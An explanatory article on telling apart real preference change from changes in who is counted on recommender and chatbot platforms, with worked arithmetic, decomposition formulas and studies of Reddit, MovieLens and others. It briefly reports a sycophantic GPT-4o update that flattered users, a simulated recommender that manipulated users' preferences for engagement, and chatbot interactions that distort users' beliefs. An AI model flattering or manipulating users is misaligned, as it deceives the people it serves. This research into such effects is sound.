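# Telling whether an AI system changed people's preferences or changed which people were counted

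## How preferences can appear to shift when no one has changed

Many people suspect that recommender systems (programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees online) and chatbots change what their users want, for instance by making them keener on political content or fonder of flattery. This is hard to test because much of the evidence consists of averages over many users. An average can rise because people changed or because it covers different people than before.

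A hypothetical video service has 1,000 users, each with a score from 0 to 10 for how much they like political videos. At the start of the year, 800 are casual viewers with a score of 2 and 200 are enthusiasts with a score of 8, so the average is 3.2. During the year, 300 casual viewers leave and 300 enthusiasts join, which raises the average to 5.0. Someone who saw only the two averages could conclude that the service had made its users like political videos more, even though no one's preference changed.

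This is an example of selection, which is any process that determines which people, or which of their actions, enter the data. Turnover is selection through people joining and leaving. Anthropic (2026) describes a likely case in its Economic Index report on the chatbot Claude. Personal matters rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. The company points to a wave of sign-ups that brought in more casual users. It also notes that some students were on winter break, and a fall in coursework raises the share of everything else.

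The average can change even if nobody joins or leaves, because analysts often count views or conversations instead of people. The result then depends on the user mix, meaning each group's share of users weighted by how active its members are. Suppose the original 1,000 users all watched ten videos a month last year, and this year the 200 enthusiasts watch forty each while the others still watch ten. Averaged over views, the score again rises from 3.2 to 5.0. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in the daily data that update LinkedIn's ranking models, which highly active members dominate. The paper reports no sign so far that this makes the rankings worse for less frequent members.

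Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way as comparisons between years. If the service opens a politics section, 180 of the enthusiasts and 60 of the casual viewers might start using it. The section's users would then have an average score of 6.5, against 2.2 for everyone else, even though the section changed no one's preferences. The gap comes from self-selection into content, which means that people choose content that fits preferences they already had.

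A change in who gives feedback can also look like a change in taste. If one user in ten answers a survey, regardless of taste, the average is 3.2. If enthusiasts become four times as likely to answer, the average rises to 5.0. Raters are seldom a representative sample of users. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes how people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave feedback than people with moderate ones. Ratings are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of a coding assistant, reports about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in some 36,000 turns of conversation, or 0.6%. If 120 of those 200 (60%) were positive, 40 more thumbs-up ratings from people who were already satisfied, or about one per 900 turns, would raise the share to 67%.

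### How systems learn from their users

Companies do not collect these signals only to study their users. They use them to build the product.

A recommender learns to predict how useful an item will be to a user in a given context, such as a time of day or a type of device (*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026). It learns from logs of many users' past behaviour, then shows the items with the highest predicted scores. Most platforms have few explicit ratings, so they rely on purchases, searches and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item). LinkedIn's ranking model estimates the chance that a member will take each of several actions on a post, such as looking at it for a long time, liking it or commenting on it. The system combines these estimates into one weighted score, which it uses to sort the posts.

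The choice of signal matters a good deal. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved from click-through rate (the share of people shown a video who click on it) to watch time and session length around 2011–2012. One explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It is still unclear whether watch time comes closer to what viewers value in retrospect.

Chatbots learn from a wider range of signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main step, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's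 behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The model was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. OpenAI's early assessment was that the user ratings, combined with other changes, had probably made the problem worse.

Continued use can also serve as a signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators because the signals from ordinary users were noisy. Users still strongly influenced which version was judged better,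 since Meta randomly assigned them to different versions for a week and compared engagement.

One of Meta's two measures, engagement depth, is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. A version that drove away the lightest users would score higher on depth even if nobody else used it more. Meta interprets depth alongside engagement breadth, which would fall in that case.

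In all of these systems, users' clicks, ratings and return visits help decide how the next version behaves, and people who click or rate more often have more influence. When approval goes up, the product may have improved, its users may have come to want what it offers, or dissatisfied users may have stopped using it.

### What a person would have wanted anyway

Suppose an analyst rules out selection and finds within-person change, meaning that the same people have different preferences than before. This does not show that the system was responsible, because elections, ageing and news also change people's preferences, and would have done so even if those people had never opened the app.

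The claim that a system changed someone is about a different quantity, the effect on preferences. This is the difference between a person's preference after using the system and what it would have been without it. For a person i, the two quantities are:

- within-person change = (i's preference now) − (i's preference before)
- effect on preferences = (i's preference now, with the system) − (i's preference now, had there been no system)

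Suppose a viewer's score for political videos goes from 4 to 7 over an election year, a within-person change of 3. If the campaign alone would have taken her to 6, the effect of the service is only 1. A second viewer scores 4 in both years, but would have dropped to 2 without the political clips the service kept showing him. His within-person change is zero, but the effect on him is 2. A before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate an effect or miss one entirely.

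Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) build their method around this kind of comparison in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They judge a recommender against "natural preference shifts", or how a user's preferences would have moved without its interference. They approximate having no recommender with one that shows items at random. In their simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pulled users' preferences into one narrow region, well away from where the random one left them. The users were artificial, and the researchers deliberately designed the environment to reward manipulation, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens to real people. The paper's more lasting point is that engagement metrics don't account for preference change, so a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still appear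 to perform well.

A study also has to define "without the system", because even a random feed exposes people to something. The effect of a video service compared with no service may differ from its effect compared with a feed in date order. In either case, nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the system, so the study has to estimate the outcome it can't observe.

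### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning makes a similar distinction between changed people and a changed set of people. Here x is what the data record about a user, and y is what that user wants or clicks on. P(x) is the distribution of users, and P(y|x) is the distribution of y among users with a given x. The overall average of y combines the two by weighting the average among users with each x by their share of all users.

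In the first example, the average was 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 last year and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.0 this year. Only the groups' shares changed. This is covariate shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays constant. The average would also have reached 5.0 if the shares had stayed the same and the casual viewers' score had risen from 2 to 4.25, since 0.8 × 4.25 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.0. That would be concept shift, a change in P(y|x).

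*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) applies the terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift" to recommenders. Covariate shift corresponds to a change in the user base, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates. Concept shift corresponds to a change in a given user's interests. The paper's example is that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes the person more interested in such stories later.

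The match with real people depends on how well x describes them. Suppose the video service records only its users' ages, and enthusiasts replace casual viewers in equal proportion in every age group. P(x) then stays the same while liking for politics rises at every age, so the data show concept shift even though no one's preferences have changed. The opposite error is also possible. LinkedIn's newer ranking model takes up to 1,000 of a member's recent posts and reactions as input. A member whose interests change will build up a different history, so part of a real change within one person can appear as a change in x.

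Comparison is also difficult when this year's users include a kind of person who was absent last year, because there is no earlier P(y|x) for that kind of person. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this mismatch leaves the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined, and proposes a replacement that analysts can estimate from finite samples alongside covariate shift. Even with this replacement, a shift in P(y|x) is not evidence that individuals changed if x leaves out what distinguishes them.

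### Why the answer matters

A change in who is counted and a change in people's preferences need different remedies. If the set of people in the data has changed, an analyst can reweight the figures to last year's user mix or seek ratings from a random sample, and the company can find out why people left. If the system has altered people's preferences, these steps don't help them, and the developer needs to change what the system shows or what its training rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing users in ways they may not want. A developer who mistakes a real change in preferences for turnover leaves that incentive in place.

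The harms differ as well. An unwanted effect on preferences harms the person whose preferences changed. Turnover can harm people who are driven out of a service they valued, even if no one's preferences change, and it misleads anyone who treats the remaining users as representative of the public.

Individual change and a change in who is counted can also happen together. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during 2024. Individuals changed somewhat, for example by writing messages 6–10% more complex over time, but the corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large because later arrivals had different habits from the start. The study measured habits of use rather than preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Both processes also appear in the University of Toronto's *U of T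 computer scientists uncover the driver of recent political polarization*. New users account for most of the polarisation on the discussion site Reddit around the 2016 US election, but some existing users polarised too.

Even when preferences only appear to shift because different people are being counted, the system may have caused that change in who is counted. Krueger and colleagues point out that the content a recommender shows can drive users away, and that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better if the remaining users are easier to predict. In their simulation, a change of training method sped up shifts in both the user base and users' interests.

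*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of such interactions rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a change of topics cannot be the whole explanation. But people discussing the same topic can still differ, and the researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to disclose it, or whether more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings. The share could also rise without anyone changing. As models make fewer basic errors, fewer people rate them down for those errors, so potentially distorting interactions make up more of the remaining ratings. The researchers add that new releases may also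 alter who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave.

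## Dividing a change in the average into arrivals, departures and change within people

An analyst who knows which users were present at both dates can work out how much of a change in the average comes from turnover and how much from change within individuals. Economists do this for firms, since an industry's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve, productive firms open or unproductive ones close. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) separates these effects with a formula that works equally well for people.

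Call the users present at both dates stayers, those present only at the later date entrants, and those present only at the earlier date leavers. If every user counts equally, the change in the mean is the sum of:

- change within people = stayers' mean now − stayers' mean before
- arrivals = entrants' share of users now × (entrants' mean − stayers' mean now)
- departures = leavers' share of users before × (stayers' mean before − leavers' mean)

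The formula is exact. The earlier mean equals the stayers' mean at that date plus the leavers' share times the gap between their mean and the stayers' mean. The later mean equals the stayers' new mean plus the corresponding term for the entrants. Subtracting the earlier mean from the later one gives the three parts above.

Suppose a video service measures how much of each user's viewing goes to partisan content. It starts with 800 moderates and 200 partisans. Half of the moderates then leave, the other half shift a little of their viewing to partisan content, and 300 new partisans join.

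| Group | Users before | Partisan viewing before | Users now | Partisan viewing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates who stay | 400 | 10% | 400 | 12% |
| Moderates who leave | 400 | 10% | – | – |
| Partisans who stay | 200 | 60% | 200 | 60% |
| New partisans | – | – | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 900 | 38.7% |

The mean nearly doubles, rising by 18.7 points. Among the 600 stayers it rises only from 26.7% to 28.0%, so change within people accounts for 1.3 points. Entrants make up a third of current users and their partisan viewing is 32 points above the stayers', which adds 10.7 points. Leavers made up 40% of the original users and their partisan viewing was 16.7 points below the stayers', so their departure adds the remaining 6.7 points.

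The 1.3 points are a net average. Here 400 people moved by 2 points and 200 did not move, but the average would be the same if 300 stayers had gone up by 10 points and 220 had gone down by 10. An analyst who wants to know whether a service is making its users' preferences diverge needs the individual changes as well as their mean.

### When active users count for more

The formula also works for averages over hours, views or comments, as long as the analyst weights every mean and share by activity. But the stayers' mean can then rise without any stayer's taste changing, because those with a stronger taste have become more active. Melitz and Polanec therefore split the stayers' part into two pieces:

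- the change in the stayers' mean when everyone counts equally
- the change in a covariance term, which is the sum over all stayers of (person's share of activity − average share) × (person's taste − average taste)

The covariance term is zero when all stayers are equally active, and positive when those with the stronger taste are more active. Suppose everyone in the example watched for the same number of hours at first, but the 200 partisans who stayed now watch twice as many hours as the 400 moderates. Averaged over hours, the stayers' partisan viewing is now 36%, rather than the 28% it would be if they were all equally active. That is a rise of 9.3 points from the original 26.7%, of which 1.3 points come from people choosing a different mix of videos and 8 come from partisans watching more of everything. This increase in partisans' viewing may matter in its own right, but it is not a stronger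 preference for partisan videos over other ones.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, treats leaving and becoming less active as the same process. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a form of it that amounts to:

change in the mean = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

For users, z is a person's taste at the start and Δz is the change in it. A person's w is their activity now divided by their activity before, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both over the original users. The covariance part measures selection, which raises the mean if people with a high z gain activity relative to everyone else. A person who leaves has a w of zero. The other part is the change in people's tastes, weighted by how active they now are. If the 300 new partisans had never joined the video service, its mean would have gone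 from 20% to 28%. The Price equation divides that rise into 6.7 points of selection and 1.3 points of change within people, the same figures as before.

The original Price equation does not readily account for new arrivals, because it traces every member of the later population back to the earlier one. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) extends it to cover migration, which for a platform means new users.

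Leavers are harder to deal with because a video service usually has no data on them after they go. Frank also derives a version that averages the change in z over the whole original population, including members who leave no descendants, but using it here would require knowing how the leavers' tastes changed. Someone who grows tired of partisan videos and quits has changed, but the data record only a departure. With such data, "change within people" therefore means change within the people who stayed.

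### New users and the polarisation of Reddit

The best-known application to a real platform concerns Reddit's polarisation around the 2016 US election. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2021) analysed 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018. They placed about 10,000 Reddit communities on a left–right scale based on which users the communities shared, without using the text of the comments. They measured a comment's polarisation as the number of standard deviations between its community and the average community, in either direction.

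From 2012 to the end of 2015, the average polarisation of political comments stayed between 1.08 and 1.28, then rose to a peak of 1.86 in November 2016. The share of political activity in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% at the peak. The rise in average polarisation came entirely from the right. In right-wing communities, the average went from 2.12 to 3.55 in the year to November 2016, while it barely moved on the left and in the centre.

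In *Quantifying social media's social structure*, Waller and Anderson tested whether users had changed by grouping them into cohorts by the year of their first comment in a political community. In most years, each cohort's polarisation stayed level or fell. But the 2016 cohort was more polarised than the others from the start, and it produced 38% of that year's political activity. The platform's polarisation rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if these newcomers had been only as polarised as the 2015 average, so by this calculation they account for about 54% of the rise. The 2017 and 2018 cohorts were less polarised than the 2016 cohort, but still more polarised than longer-standing users.

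They also compared individual users with themselves a year earlier, counting only those with at least ten political comments in both months. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of these users had moved at least one standard deviation towards the political extremes. The figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. The researchers conclude that individual polarisation is rare.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports for 2016. The whole platform's average rose by less than 0.8 standard deviations, so every user could have moved by that amount without anyone reaching the threshold. Every active cohort also polarised at the same time in 2016, newer cohorts more than older ones. This does not prove that individuals changed, because a cohort's average can also rise when its moderate members leave or comment less. But it does mean that the 2016 newcomers account for only part of the rise.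 The timing suggests a response to outside events such as the election, since a user's polarisation was unrelated to how long they had been active.

"New" here means new to political communities, so someone who had spent years discussing video games on Reddit and became political in 2016 counts as an arrival, even though that person may have changed a great deal. Waller and Anderson checked one such route, in which users first join communities that are not about politics but have a strongly partisan membership, then move on to openly partisan ones. In any month, at most 27% of users in openly partisan communities had earlier commented in a left-leaning community of this kind, and the maximum was also 27% for right-leaning ones. Their check leaves out people who came to politics from elsewhere on the site. Someone who opens a second account would also count as new.

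The researchers chose Reddit partly because it had very little personalised recommendation in this period, and they wanted to observe how people sort themselves when an algorithm doesn't choose content for them individually. Their results show that a platform can polarise without a personalised recommender, but they can't show that recommenders don't change people's preferences.

### Trends that reverse within groups

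Turnover can do more than exaggerate a change. It can make the average move in the opposite direction from the people in it.

Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found this in the length of Reddit comments. Between 2008 and 2014, the average comment became 14% shorter, but comments by people who joined in 2008 became 16% longer. Among people who joined in 2010, comments became 11% longer by 2014. Every yearly cohort wrote longer comments over time, after an initial drop. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments from the start and were much more numerous. A site manager who looked only at that average might have concluded that users were putting in less effort.

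This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses once the data are split into groups. Splitting by cohort removes the effect of new arrivals, but people also leave each cohort, so Barbosa and colleagues split the cohorts again by how long users stayed on the site. Comments still became longer in every group. Departures could not explain the increase, because users who left early tended to write longer comments, so losing them would have lowered the average.

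The average number of posts per user rose over time within cohorts, as comment length did, but it rose because less active users left sooner. When Barbosa and colleagues separated users by how long they stayed, they found that people were about as active at the beginning as they would ever be. Only the trend in comment length reflected a change in the people who stayed.

The same thing can happen within minutes. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a study of Facebook in which users seemed to spend more time on each item as a session went on. Among sessions of equal length, time per item fell. People who view items quickly tend to have shorter sessions, so they drop out of the average earlier than slower viewers. Someone who took the rising average as a sign of growing interest could get the direction of change wrong.

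Lerman proposes testing for this problem by shuffling the data to break any real link between the two things being compared. If a trend remains in the shuffled data as a whole but disappears within groups, differences between the groups may be producing it. The test only helps if the analyst has found the right groups. One study tested whether online shoppers wait longer before making more expensive purchases. After the researchers shuffled the prices, the combined data still showed a link between price and waiting time, because frequent buyers tend to buy cheaper things. Among shoppers with exactly five purchases, only the real data showed the link, which supported the idea that people wait until they can afford the next purchase.

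Splitting the data sometimes shows that people themselves changed. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, studied some 123 million comments by about a million randomly chosen Reddit users. A machine-learning model scored each comment for toxicity, meaning how hateful, aggressive or disrespectful it was. The researchers grouped users by the total number of comments they ever made, which limits the distortion from less active people leaving. In Reddit's early years, users became less toxic over their time on the site, but those who started after about 2013 became more toxic. Heavy users were more toxic than light users from their first comment, so using the site did not create that gap. The later change may have little to do with Reddit, since the researchers found a similar reversal among Wikipedia editors.

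### Who spoke and who changed

When full individual histories are hard to use, an analyst can still ask how the average would have moved if only the mix of users had changed, or only the opinions within each group. Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson did this in *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* for Reddit discussions of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. They collected 1.22 million comments by 340,000 authors and used a language model to classify each comment as supportive (1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). Average support fell between mid-2016 and early 2019, then largely recovered by 2022.

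The researchers divided users into cohorts by the year of their first Reddit comment and constructed two hypothetical histories:

- only the mix changes: each cohort keeps its long-run average opinion, while its share of the comments varies as it really did
- only opinions change: each cohort keeps its long-run average share, while its opinion varies as it really did

Both histories resembled the real one in shape. Their correlation with actual support was 0.79 when only the mix changed and 0.994 when only opinions changed. The errors differed more clearly, averaging about 0.05 per quarter in the predicted score when only the mix changed and about 0.005 when only opinions changed. Newer cohorts were less supportive than older ones, so their arrival mattered, but changes in opinion within cohorts explain the fall and recovery far better.

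Every cohort could have become more favourable without anyone changing their mind. A cohort is the group of people who joined in the same year, but the members who discussed basic income in 2016 need not be those who discussed it in 2020. Andrew Yang made the policy central to his 2020 presidential campaign, and a forum for his supporters was among the ten largest sources of comments. The campaign may therefore have drawn in people who already supported basic income. The same caution applies when analysts split chatbot trends by topic.

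The classifier adds some uncertainty. It matched the researchers' labels for only 61% of 95 sampled comments, although it confused support with opposition in just six. Its errors matter most if they become more or less common over time, because that could create a false trend.

### The choice of baseline

Every decomposition has to compare entrants and leavers with something. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with stayers at the later date, and leavers with stayers at the earlier date. Other methods use a single benchmark for everyone, such as the overall mean at the earlier date or the average of the earlier and later means. All of them add up to the same total, but they divide it differently. For the video service, the results in percentage points are:

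| Benchmark | Stayers | Arrivals | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers at the same date | 1.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Average of the two overall means | 0.7 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Overall mean at the earlier date | 1.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |

The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the new arrivals' contribution. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing grew by about 50% between 1995 and 2000. New firms contributed 9.9 points of that growth when measured against the 1995 average, but reduced it by 2.3 points when measured against surviving firms in 2000. They were less productive than their established competitors, but the whole sector had improved so much that they were still well above the 1995 average. Melitz and Polanec regard the higher figure as biased because it counts sector-wide growth as part of the new firms' contribution.

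In the Reddit study, Waller and Anderson compared both newcomers and existing users with the previous year's platform average, and every cohort moved in 2016. Newcomers were roughly twice as far above the 2015 average as existing users were. If newcomers are instead compared with existing users in 2016, the published figures suggest that their contribution drops from about 54% of the rise to about 26%. Without the newcomers' comments, polarisation would have risen by roughly three-quarters as much.

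Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 54% describes what would have happened if newcomers had resembled the users of 2015, and the 26% describes how much their presence raised the average in 2016. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether existing users changed, because the higher one attributes part of a general shift to the people who arrived during it. Neither figure supports the idea that turnover alone polarised Reddit.

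The remaining three-quarters was not necessarily change within people either. Waller and Anderson's calculation doesn't separate out departures, so when moderates leave, it attributes the effect to existing users. For the video service, their method would attribute 5.3 points to existing users, when only 1.3 came from people watching differently. It also counts comments instead of people, so it would attribute a rise to existing users if the more partisan among them simply commented more.

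Even with an agreed baseline and complete data on who stayed, these formulas divide up the change without identifying its causes. Frank describes the Price equation as a mathematical identity, which means that it holds whatever caused the change. At the video service, a political campaign could have caused all 1.3 points of change within people, and the service itself could have caused the 6.7 points from departures if its partisan videos drove the moderates away.

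## Measuring preferences when the system chooses what people see

In the video service example, the moderates who stayed went from 10% to 12% partisan viewing. The decomposition counted this as change within people, but the service may simply have shown them more partisan videos. Exposure, meaning what a system shows or says to a person, affects what people click on and watch even when their tastes stay the same. Those clicks and views then help determine what the system shows next.

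Suppose a feed covers two topics, A and B. Topic A makes up a share s of the items, and a user clicks on A items at rate a and on B items at rate b. Then:

A's share of clicks = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If the user likes both topics equally, a = b and the formula reduces to s. Raising A's share of the feed from 50% to 80% then raises its share of clicks from 50% to 80%, although the user's taste hasn't changed. An analyst who has only the clicks would mistake this for a strong new preference for A.

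The effect can build up if the system learns from the clicks. Suppose it sets A's share of each new feed equal to A's share of the last round of clicks, starting from an even split, with a = 0.12 and b = 0.10. The odds of A (its share divided by B's share) then grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After one round A has 54.5% of the clicks, which reflects a slight preference fairly well. Its share rises to 71% after five rounds and about 86% after ten, even though the person's two click rates stay the same.

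Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommendations in communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared standard recommenders with an ideal one that knew how much each user would value each item, and measured how much similar users' consumption overlapped. When a recommender trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen under the ideal recommender. When it retrained every round on all the data so far, their behaviour became more and more alike without making them better off. Inferring tastes from consumption would have led to the false conclusion that users' tastes were converging. The simulation doesn't measure how much of this happens on real platforms, but it shows that convergence in behaviour is weak evidence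 of convergence in taste.

### Dividing clicks by exposure

The simplest correction is to divide the clicks on a topic by the number of times the feed showed it. In the example, this gives 12% for A and 10% for B in every round, so the apparent change disappears. The analyst needs a log of everything the system displayed, including items that people scrolled past. Outside researchers rarely have one, so some use bots that imitate users.

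An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how much exposure can affect behavior. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign that promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform made one such clip more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. This increased their late-night use, which was 14.75% higher than the control group's in the week of the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

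What people watched also changed. Over those eight weeks, games made up about 4.16% of the videos that the treatment group played, against 3.99% in the control group. The feed's recommendations account for nearly all of this difference, because games made up about 4.07% of the videos recommended to the treatment group, against 3.92% for the control group. The difference in viewing is therefore little evidence of a growing taste for games.

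Luo and colleagues conclude that people's responses to the clips led the recommender to change what it showed them. The data fit this explanation, but it is hard to be sure because the treatment group did more of its viewing late at night, when people may watch more games anyway. A new habit of staying up late could also outlast the campaign.

Click rates per exposure are comparable over time only if items are shown under the same conditions. Position on the page strongly affects clicks. Chaney and colleagues approximate real click data with a curve that gives an item in tenth place about a sixth of the weight it would have in first place. If a feed moves A items up the page, their click rate rises even if people's tastes haven't changed.

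A personalised feed also determines which people see which topic. Suppose half of all users click on 20% of the items they see on topic A, and the other half click on 4%. The overall click rate is 12% if both halves see A equally often, but 16.8% if the feed shows A four times as often to the keener half. A recommender that gets better at finding people who like A will therefore make A look more popular, even if nobody likes it more than before.

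### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Analysts can correct for this if they know how likely the system was to show each item to each person. They divide each click by that probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring. In the example, suppose the feed had an 80% chance of showing an A item to a fan and a 20% chance of showing it to anyone else. A fan's click then counts as 1.25 clicks and anyone else's as 5, which brings the average back to 12%.

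The method fails for items that the system had no chance of showing. Many recommenders show only the items with the highest scores, so everything else has a probability of zero. Very small probabilities can also make the result unreliable, because a click on an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing counts as much as 1,000 clicks on an item that always appears. A few such clicks can dominate the result.

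The weights also have to change over time, because a study of preference change can't assume that tastes stay fixed. *It Is Different When Items Are Older* (Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2022) shows that fixed weights give the wrong answer when both tastes and the chance of recording them change. Suppose viewers would give a film 5 stars in its first year and 3 stars in its second, and the data contain 80% of the first-year ratings but only 20% of the second-year ones. The recorded average is 4.6, but the true average is 4. A single weight for the film leaves the average at 4.6 because it treats both years alike, whereas separate weights for each year bring it down to 4.

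A platform can record how likely it was to show an item, but analysts have to estimate how likely a person was to rate it. People tend to rate films they like more often than films they don't, which biases the ratings. The weights Huang and colleagues propose remove this bias only if the estimated probabilities are accurate for every period. Early evidence for weighting is encouraging but limited. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that it could make simulated users better off and their behaviour less uniform.

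### Showing some items at random

A platform can avoid estimating the chance of exposure by filling a small part of the feed, perhaps 1%, with random items. If the click rate on topic A rises in this part of the feed, the recommender's choice of items can't be the reason. Random items also fill gaps in the data. Luo and colleagues describe how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a topic rarely shows them that topic, so it collects few of the clicks that would correct the mistake.

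The main limitation is the amount of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in A's click rate from 10% to 12% at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 3,800 random showings of A before the change and as many after it, assuming that clicks are independent. Users of the Chinese platform see roughly 400 videos a day, so a 1% slice gives each of them four random videos. If half of those are about A, 2,000 users provide enough data for one measurement in a day, but a single user would need more than five years. A random slice can therefore track the average taste of a group, but it can rarely show that a particular person changed. To rule out turnover, the analyst also has to compare the same group of people both times.

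The platform must also decide which items to draw from. Most items in a large catalogue interest hardly anyone, so drawing at random from the whole catalogue annoys users and produces few clicks. Drawing only from items that the recommender already scores highly gives better data, but it lets the recommender influence the sample again.

When a feed includes some randomly chosen items, the rest of the feed can still affect how people respond to them. Someone who has just watched twenty football clips may skip a randomly chosen clip that they would have enjoyed on another day. Even a perfect measurement of people's current preferences would not by itself show the system's effect on those preferences.

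### Asking people directly

Researchers can also ask people what they think of an item before the system recommends it. The best public data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site run by researchers. For *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues showed a row of eight films on the site's home page from March 2023 to May 2024. Members who had not seen a film could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. The site picked three of the eight at random from a pool that leaned towards popular films, and four from the hundred unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for that member.

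Few members answered. The site made about 3 million requests and received 28,457 expected ratings from 3,199 people, while another 19,182 people never gave one. A film's popularity was almost unrelated to whether people answered, so popularity probably didn't skew which films got answers, but this is little evidence of whether the people who answered were typical.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared 551 of these expectations, from 277 members, with the ratings the same people gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, against 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding people's expectations to all the machine predictions reduced the mean squared error by 26%, so people evidently know things about their own tastes that the rating data don't contain. But the recommenders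 did as well or better for old films with many ratings.

Only about 2% of the expectations were followed by a usable rating, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at films that members had rated years earlier but now reported as unseen. Members' expectations correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, which the expectations could not have influenced. This is a clever check, although people may judge a film they have forgotten somewhat differently from one they have never seen.

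These studies show that asking people can measure their preferences at one moment. To measure change, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly about new items of a similar kind. They would also have to hide the system's predictions, because earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues cite found that people's ratings move towards a predicted rating they can see. People who have used a recommender for years have already seen many of its recommendations, even if the film they are asked about is new.

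Some feed experiments use more general surveys, which can ask about topics instead of particular items. The questions then don't depend on what the feed showed people, but comparing answers over time depends on similar people responding each time and understanding the questions in the same way.

Choices outside the system are harder to dismiss than statements about preferences. A researcher could look at which books someone borrows from a library, or offer people the same menu of ten videos at the start and end of a year. Recommendations may also influence everyday choices, since a library may make its own and another video service certainly will. A fixed menu avoids those recommendations, but people may choose differently when they know a researcher is watching.

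### Learning, habit and satiation

Someone's choices under identical conditions can really change even if their taste hasn't, because they may have learned about an option they would always have liked. In the economic model that Aridor and his co-authors use, how much a person would enjoy a film is fixed, but they are unsure of it until they watch it. Recommendations can then change what they choose by changing how much they expect to enjoy each film.

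Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment with 1,006 MovieLens users. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. It asked users what ratings they expected to give films in the first and second groups, which drew their attention to the second group without recommending it. The third group was the control. Users watched 1.2% of the control films, about 1.4% of the films they were only asked about and about 3.0% of the films in the recommended group.

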